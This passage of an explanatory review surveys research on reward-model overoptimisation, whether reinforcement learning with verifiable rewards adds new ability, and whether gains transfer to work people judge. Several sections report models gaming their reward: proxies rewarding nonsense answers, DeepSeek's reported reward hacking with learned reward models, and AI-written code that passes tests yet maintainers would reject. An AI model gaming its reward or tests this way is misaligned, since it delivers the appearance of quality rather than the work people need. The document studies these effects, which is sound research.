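Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it had a hundred answers to choose from, it picked one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Individual questions don't follow the curve neatly, but mistakes like this bring the average down.

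For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = a/b − 1, and the gain there is b × d. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72 with a gain of 1.36. Larger proxies had nearly the same a but a smaller b. Reducing b to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.48 and raises the gain to 1.79, so a better reward model allows more training before the peak and a larger gain from it. The distances for the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement.

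Random noise explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score two points above the mean then exceed the mean quality by only one point on average, because noise contributes as much to high scores as quality does. This effect can shrink the gain from picking high-scoring answers, but it can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold scores mainly to answers that differ from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

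The KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Collecting new comparisons partway through training should help more. They estimate that splitting the same total distance into k stages, each with a newly trained reward model, adds b × d × log k to the gain. In the example with b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, two stages would add 0.94 to the gain of 1.36. They assume that a and b stay the same from one stage to the next, which they did not test.

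The decline also occurs with direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the decline.

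These experiments measure how far a policy's answers can drift from what the gold model or GPT-4 prefers, which may differ from what people want. When Gao and colleagues used their proxy to pick the best of 30,000 answers to the riddle, it selected one about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the answer about a sponge. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their method leaves out is the difference between the labels and what people intend, a gap that Wen and colleagues measured.

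### What more comparisons add

A reward model needs a minimum amount of data to be useful. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the benefit grows after that. They model the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If training uses M comparisons and keeps the policy within a KL divergence of K, the average gain can't exceed

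σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a new prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of a larger group is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one, so the limit rises slowly with M. If p is 0.01 and K is large, the limit is 3.26σ for 10,000 comparisons, 3.90σ for 100,000 and 4.45σ for a million.

The formula also indicates how hard to optimise. K should grow in step with log(pM), so with ten times as many comparisons, the KL divergence can be about 2.3 larger. For best-of-n sampling, this means choosing from about ten times as many answers. A smaller K leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

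The independence assumption is unrealistic because a reward model can apply what it learned from one answer to similar ones, which p captures only crudely. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on language models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the raters and labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues recorded each proxy's highest average gold score.

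A curve based on √log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peak scores when the labels were free of noise. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted almost equally well, but curves based on M or √M did much worse. On the √log M curve, matching the gain from a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would take a further 4,000-fold increase, to about 1.2 billion. On the log M curve, it would take another 500-fold increase, to 150 million. The two curves give very different estimates of the comparisons needed, but on both, scores keep improving and further gains soon become impractical to achieve by adding comparisons alone.

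This pattern changed little when Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with noisy labels. About a third of these labels differed from the clean ones, but the √log M curve still explained about 95 to 96% of the variation. The noise was random and concentrated on close pairs, unlike the shared errors of Wen and colleagues' raters. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human raters or train a policy with reinforcement learning, and they leave both for later work.

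### A better use for unreliable comparisons

How developers use the comparisons also matters. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used small models in place of unreliable people. In one test, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote example solutions to school mathematics problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate them. The larger model became more accurate than the examples, though less accurate than it would have been if trained on correct ones.

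They then trained the larger model on the small model's comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common direct alignment algorithm. This produced little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. Training on comparisons from a judge that knew the correct answers did improve it. The difficulty was in setting the KL penalty, because with unreliable comparisons a weak penalty led to overoptimization and a strong one kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the mistakes it had copied.

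Their alternative uses the comparisons to repair the examples. They split the examples in half and train a separate model on each half. Each model then writes new answers to the prompts it hasn't seen. A rater compares each new answer with the existing one, and the preferred answer stays in the data. At most 15% of the examples change per round, and they then train a new model from scratch on the revised set. A mistaken choice puts one bad example into the data, but the new model is never rewarded for pleasing the rater.

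Ye and colleagues argue that the data improve as long as the rater picks the better answer more than half the time, but this also depends on how good the new answers are. Suppose that for each of 100 prompts, either the existing answer or the new one is right, but not both, and a rater picks the right one 60% of the time. The data will then contain 60 right answers, which is an improvement if 40 of the existing answers were right but a decline if 70 were. The method therefore relies on models improving on the examples they learn from, and it may stop working as the data get better.

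Refinement consistently did better than DPO in tests on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. The raters' choices were unreliable but still necessary. Performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced examples with new answers without asking a rater.

In another experiment, online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions. In other tasks, they had 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described woodland missing from maps. A later rater replaced this with the model's answer, which correctly described a machine learning method that combines decision trees. Over two rounds, each with 1,000 comparisons per method, a 70-billion-parameter model improved more with refinement than with DPO, as judged by GPT-4o.

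The trial is weaker evidence about work that is too hard for people to judge. Its results most resembled the simulations in which the examples were unreliable but the comparisons were accurate, so the workers apparently could choose well even in under a minute. Ye and colleagues suggest competition mathematics or programming as a harder test. They also compared refinement only with DPO, and refinement may have less of an advantage over RLHF with a separate reward model and PPO.

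## Experiments: whether automatic scoring adds new ability

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, without human raters or a reward model. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of imitating human demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, explains that it skipped this stage because human patterns of reasoning might keep a model from finding better ones. *Nature* published a version of the report that September.

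The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, which a program judged with answer keys and tests, and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Each of 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, about 5.3 million attempts in all.

R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer answers and recheck its work, although the reward didn't measure either.

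DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. Retraining them would also have taken more compute and complicated the process. The finished model, R1, learned from preference-based reward models on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage. DeepSeek found that more steps with these reward models could lead to reward hacking.

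The model's AIME score may have risen because training taught it to solve problems that were beyond it, or because training made it more reliable at using methods it already had, which researchers call sharpening. If RLVR only sharpens, the starting model's abilities limit what training can achieve, even when the referee is perfect.

### When every attempt fails

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its attempts fail. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 1.6% of groups contain a correct answer, so a pass through 1,000 such questions yields about 16 useful groups. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it would take about 60 passes to get one useful group, and R1-Zero's training made only 1.6 passes through its questions.

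Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, contrast language-model training with Go, which a program can learn from scratch. Even if both players in a Go game move at random, one of them wins, but random tokens almost never form a correct solution. A language model therefore needs its earlier training to produce its first correct solutions. Yue and colleagues suggest that this dependence also keeps the model close to what the base model would write, because attempts unlike that are mostly nonsense and get no reward.

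The barrier is not absolute, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small. The same network answers every question, so practice on solvable problems can raise its chances on the others. Developers can help by giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. Experiments are needed to measure how much any of this helps.

### Counting the problems a model can solve

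Average accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is correct. To look for abilities that a model shows only rarely, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's score on a test is the average over the problems. Imagine a base model that solves every problem 2% of the time. After training, it solves half of them 80% of the time and never solves the rest:

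| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 4 | 8% | 50% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is twenty times as accurate on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts. On any single problem, raising the chance of success per attempt also raises pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. A trained model can therefore fall behind only if training has lowered its chance of success per attempt on some problems.

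Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so researchers usually make a larger number, n, count the c correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. With one success in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

A high pass@k is not always useful in practice. In the example, about five of the base model's 256 attempts at a problem are correct, and a user without an answer key would have to find them. With a proof assistant to identify the correct attempts, though, the base model would be the better choice for anyone who could run all 256.

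### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and one was a Llama model. The trained versions did better when allowed only a few attempts per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

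They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

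From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from training too many times on the same small set of problems.

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

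Pass@k can also show when training adds new ability. A Qwen model trained to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored consistently above its base model. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current RLVR does not.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) later reported the same crossing, with base models matching or overtaking GRPO-trained ones as k grows to 256. It proposes a modified training method to limit the loss in performance at large k.

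*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) goes further, claiming in its subtitle that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. This is too strong as a claim about test averages. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and all of them left pass@256 within about two points of the base model's. One of them, Reinforce++, slightly raised pass@256 on all three problem sets while also raising pass@1.

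Yue and colleagues' own training runs were small. Their 450 steps amount to about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total, with a far smaller model. They also tested models that other groups had trained for longer, including DAPO-32B, and found the same crossing on AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a trained model stay ahead.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

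Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guess is right 0.1% of the time, but 1,024 random guesses include the right answer 64% of the time. At large k, a base model could therefore get credit for problems it can't solve.

Yue and colleagues recognised this risk and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems. It also had one for five of six AIME 2024 problems, after they set aside an ambiguous case. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

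Such reading is difficult. For example, one base-model answer that they print as correct contains two addition errors. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model reaches the right answer, 73, and grading against an answer key would give the solution full marks.

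Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. An attempt counts only if both the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before answering) and the answer are correct. They compared DAPO-32B with its Qwen2.5 base model. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead through 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

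They also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. If 20% of attempts reason correctly, and 90% of those reach the right answer compared with 30% of the flawed attempts, the average reward is 0.42 with a standard deviation of about 0.49. GRPO then gives sound reasoning an average advantage of +0.97 and flawed reasoning −0.24. This works only if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than any shortcut does.

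When Wen, Liu and colleagues repeated the training, flawed reasoning became less common. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

The evidence for this reply is narrow because it comes from one pair of models. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, with manual checks on some of the hardest problems, and it may have been biased toward the trained model's style. The trained model had little advantage on two easier tests and none on Minerva. Wen, Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because it was trained only on math problems with whole-number answers.

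### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that most experiments stop too soon. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent version of the policy, so the penalty didn't keep pulling the policy back to where it began. DeepSeek did the same every 400 steps.

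*ProRL* reports that the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every time. But it also acknowledges losses in pass@k, as Wen, Liu and colleagues point out. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the result is about extending a reasoning model rather than creating one from a model trained only to predict text.

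Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose families of programming problems on which the starting model failed every attempt and so earned no reward under all-or-nothing scoring. They first gave credit for each test passed, so that training could distinguish a poor program from a worse one, and then rewarded only complete solutions. Success stayed near zero for a long time before rising abruptly. Partial credit can therefore help a model learn to solve problems that it would not learn from all-or-nothing scoring alone, at least when the tests break a problem into useful steps.

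Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile these results with those of Yue and colleagues. They began with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because this let them control everything it had learned. They trained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then applied GRPO. Coverage shrank when the GRPO training emphasised the common digits. When it emphasised the rare ones, coverage grew at first but later declined as the network forgot the common ones. Coverage did not shrink in this way in a network that started from random weights.

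They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems of different difficulty. These are its pass@128 scores on three tests after 512 steps:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems slightly raised coverage on two of the three tests, while training on easy ones lowered it on all three. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-problem run to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. The overall average did not show these gains because the model was forgetting how to solve other problems as it learned new ones.

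The base model may have been able to solve some of those problems. A problem with a 1% success rate goes unsolved in 128 attempts about 28% of the time, so the base model would probably solve a few if given another 128 attempts. This can't easily explain a steady rise during training, especially as training on the full set produced no comparable gain. However, the improvements in the table are about one point or less and come from a single small model.

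*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines which tokens in an answer account for the effect of RLVR. On 120 AIME problems, RLVR raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. It also made the model's answers more alike. Sixteen answers to the same problem had an average of 3.2 different openings, down from 15.6 before training. The researchers then let the base model write the answers but replaced a few of its tokens with the trained model's choices. This mixture had a higher pass@256 than the trained model.

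In one example, the base model finds two families of solutions but ignores their overlap, so it counts some solutions twice. With the replacement tokens, it checks for the overlap and gets the right answer. This suggests that the base model can do most of the reasoning but misses a few important decisions. Simple sharpening, which only favours answers the base model already rates as likely, did not consistently match the improvement, so it doesn't fully explain it.

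Two other recent papers disagree. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This result covers only one kind of reasoning and doesn't rule out new combinations of existing skills.

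### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested whether the scores have to be right at all. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
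| Chance, regardless of the answer | 21.4 points |
| The required format | 13.8 points |

A random reward can't teach mathematics, because it doesn't depend on the answer. In Rad and colleagues' model, its J is zero and the policy drifts. Shao and colleagues attribute the direction of the drift to the cap on updates. With a 20% cap, a token with a 5% probability can rise only to 6% in one update, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to do.

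This model often worked through problems by writing Python code without running it, and this approach happened to help. Random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models didn't have this tendency, and the spurious rewards often failed to improve them.

Familiar test problems may also have contributed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH-500 questions when given only the first part, which suggests that the questions were in their training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, accurate rewards produced steady improvement, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

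A large gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is therefore weak evidence that RLVR taught it new mathematics. A fair test needs a control run with random rewards, a second model family, and problems written after the model's training data ended. Few of the experiments on either side of the dispute meet all three conditions. Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5; Wen, Liu and colleagues used it for their comparison; and Nguyen and colleagues trained it. *ProRL* also started from a Qwen-based model. The objection applies less to comparisons at large k, because a habit that training only strengthens would already appear in some of the base model's many attempts.

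### How gains grow with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to study how accuracy rises during training. Their recipe, ScaleRL, followed an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, A the accuracy at which the curve flattens and C the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. With the made-up values R₀ = 30%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 hours, accuracy is 45% after 10,000 hours, 52.5% after 30,000 and 57.3% after 100,000, so the last 70,000 hours add less than five points.

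The curve, fitted to the early part of a run, correctly predicted the run's course up to 100,000 hours. Many design choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly affected how quickly accuracy approached its ceiling, A. Larger models and longer permitted answers raised A itself. A short run can therefore be misleading, because the method that learns fastest at first may level off at a lower accuracy.

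The formula has a built-in ceiling, A, so a good fit does not prove that further training could never exceed it. A also describes only one combination of model, method and problems, so changing any of them means fitting a new curve.

Leading companies have kept putting more compute into this kind of training. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Most of the experiments on new ability used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and far less compute, so their results may not hold for these companies' largest runs. The ScaleRL curves don't settle whether training adds new ability, because they track average accuracy, which can rise when a model solves new problems or when it solves ones it could already solve more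 often.

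## Comparisons: whether gains carry over to work people must judge

The experiments on new ability tested models on problems that a program can score, but a program can't score most of the work people are paid for. If a model needed separate scores to learn each kind of work, developers would have to find people to judge all the kinds a program can't. They would need far fewer judges if practice on mathematics and code also made a model better at writing legal briefs or running projects.

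### The laboratories' bet and Patel's doubt

According to Patel, the leading AI companies are betting on this kind of transfer. They expect a model trained on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, to learn general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. The model could then learn a particular job while doing it. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so if a model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) could hold six months of work, the model might learn the role with no further training.

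Patel doubts that these gains will carry over to work whose results come slowly and only once. His examples are advising Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate campaign and building SpaceX from $100 million in 2002. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models can get worse when they handle longer contexts than they trained on. Patel infers that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, let alone for running a business. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since Amodei was talking about the length of text, not about whether one skill helps with another. Patel calls the strength of the transfer "an open empirical question".

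To find out whether gains carry over, researchers need to compare copies of one model that differ only in their training, on work that no program can score. Comparing one model's results on checkable and uncheckable work is much easier, but a gap between them could have other causes, such as the uncheckable work being harder.

### A controlled comparison

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a small version of the controlled experiment. RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both the prompts and the source of the reward, so the researchers varied each separately. Every main run started from the same 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO settings.

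The prompts came from three pools: competition mathematics, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests. A check against the answer key could supply the reward for the first two pools, and a reward model, which was not given an answer key, could supply it for any pool.

MATH-500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests. On these two, an AI judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is a win rate, which AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length. These are the scores, in percent:

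| Prompts | Source of reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Answer key | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
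| Half many subjects, half chat | Answer key for subjects, reward model for chat | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Answer key for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The type of training made little difference to scores on mathematics and programming. Training on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics, raised MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on competition problems did. Results on the open-ended tests varied widely. Training on mathematics with an answer key raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9-point gain from training on chat prompts with a reward model. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71% of the gain from chat prompts.

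Training on more checkable questions did not close this gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many questions from the multi-subject pool, scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the two open-ended tests. A reward model was not enough by itself either. It added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the multi-subject prompts but 4.4 with mathematics prompts, probably because two solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways that matter, apart from the answer.

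Even the transfer from mathematics may be smaller than it looks, because a model can win many comparisons just by learning to finish its answers. The starting model had not learned to hold a conversation, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran on until they hit the length limit. After training on mathematics with an answer key, only 3% did.

Yin and colleagues also repeated four of the runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer requests. Training on mathematics with an answer key raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. The gain from mathematics was therefore only 17% of the gain from chat on AlpacaEval 2 and 6% on Arena-Hard. However, this model improved by just 3.2 points on MATH-500, so it had little new skill to carry over.

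Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, needs similar caution. Shao and colleagues had found that a Qwen model improved at mathematics even with random rewards. Yin and colleagues did not run a random-reward control, so the chat training may have brought out habits that the model already had. Format also affects the programming scores. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, the HumanEval score had fallen from the starting model's 58.5 to 7.3, and it later rose to 82.9. Format does not explain the gains on MATH-500, though, where an error analysis found that nearly all the improvement came from fewer reasoning mistakes.

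The experiment's main weakness is that no person rated the open-ended answers. The AI judges may share preferences with the reward model, which would favour the runs trained on its scores. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but ranked the runs in the same order. On AlpacaEval 2, it gave 21.9 to chat training and 8.9 to training on mathematics with an answer key. The chat-trained model also stayed ahead on Arena-Hard, 77.0 to 62.8, after an adjustment for length and formatting. These checks make it unlikely that the lead comes from longer answers or one judge's biases, but people might still disagree with both judges.

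Training on checkable tasks can also undo some of a model's quality on open-ended ones. When Yin and colleagues trained on chat and then on mathematics with an answer key, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. The reverse order gave a MATH-500 score of 83.2, the best of any 4-billion-parameter run, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3, but it used twice as much training as a single stage.

Yin and colleagues' comparison is the only one of these that isolates the effect of training with a checker. It counts against the idea that models automatically get better at conversation as they get better at mathematics, at least for small models that write one answer at a time. The laboratories hope gains will carry over with far more training on long tasks in varied environments, which Yin and colleagues did not test.

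### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a direct comparison of machine and human judgment, because a program can test the same code that a person reads. In August 2025 METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the tests that would score its work, so it could not write code to fit them.

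The model passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and found none that a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a project, could merge as they stood. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, two had other quality problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took.

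Four submissions is a very small sample, and METR's reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. A larger comparison by METR (2026) addressed both problems by having four active maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The changes covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

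The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score.

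METR's method made some gap almost inevitable, because it counted any change that failed the tests as rejected. Before the correction, the maintainers' rate could therefore never exceed the tests' rate. A human developer's first draft would also score lower under the stricter standard. The agents had one attempt each and no reviewer's comments, and METR says it is not claiming a limit on what they can do. Better instructions might fix many of the faults.

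The trend in the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance by maintainers would be more informative, because the gap should widen if training on tests improves only what tests measure. It seemed to widen, with acceptance rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score (standard error 5.5). But when METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence either way.

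### Research without an answer key

Agents already beat experts at some research tasks that have a fixed measure of success, such as making a small language model train faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without such a measure, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resemble the data it was built for.

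An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The failure was not in the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

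The agents' failures were mostly errors of judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours using small or artificial datasets, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no good detector of this kind could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

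The agents could consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad might supply rewards for training. But the agents' reviewer saw only papers that deserved rejection, so it may reject everything.

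The contrast between the engineering and the judgement fits the idea that models learn what checkers reward, but doesn't establish it, because nobody varied the training and a conference paper is harder than the engineering inside it. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and no human researcher attempted them in six days for comparison. The agent software also crashed 14 times in one run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The crashes are a less likely explanation, though, because most of the failures recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software.

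The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Other experts can check the verdict on the persona paper because that agent's work is public.

### What workers would accept

Results on two research questions provide little evidence about ordinary jobs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from the US government's database of occupations, limited to those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. People with experience of the work rated models' answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a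 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

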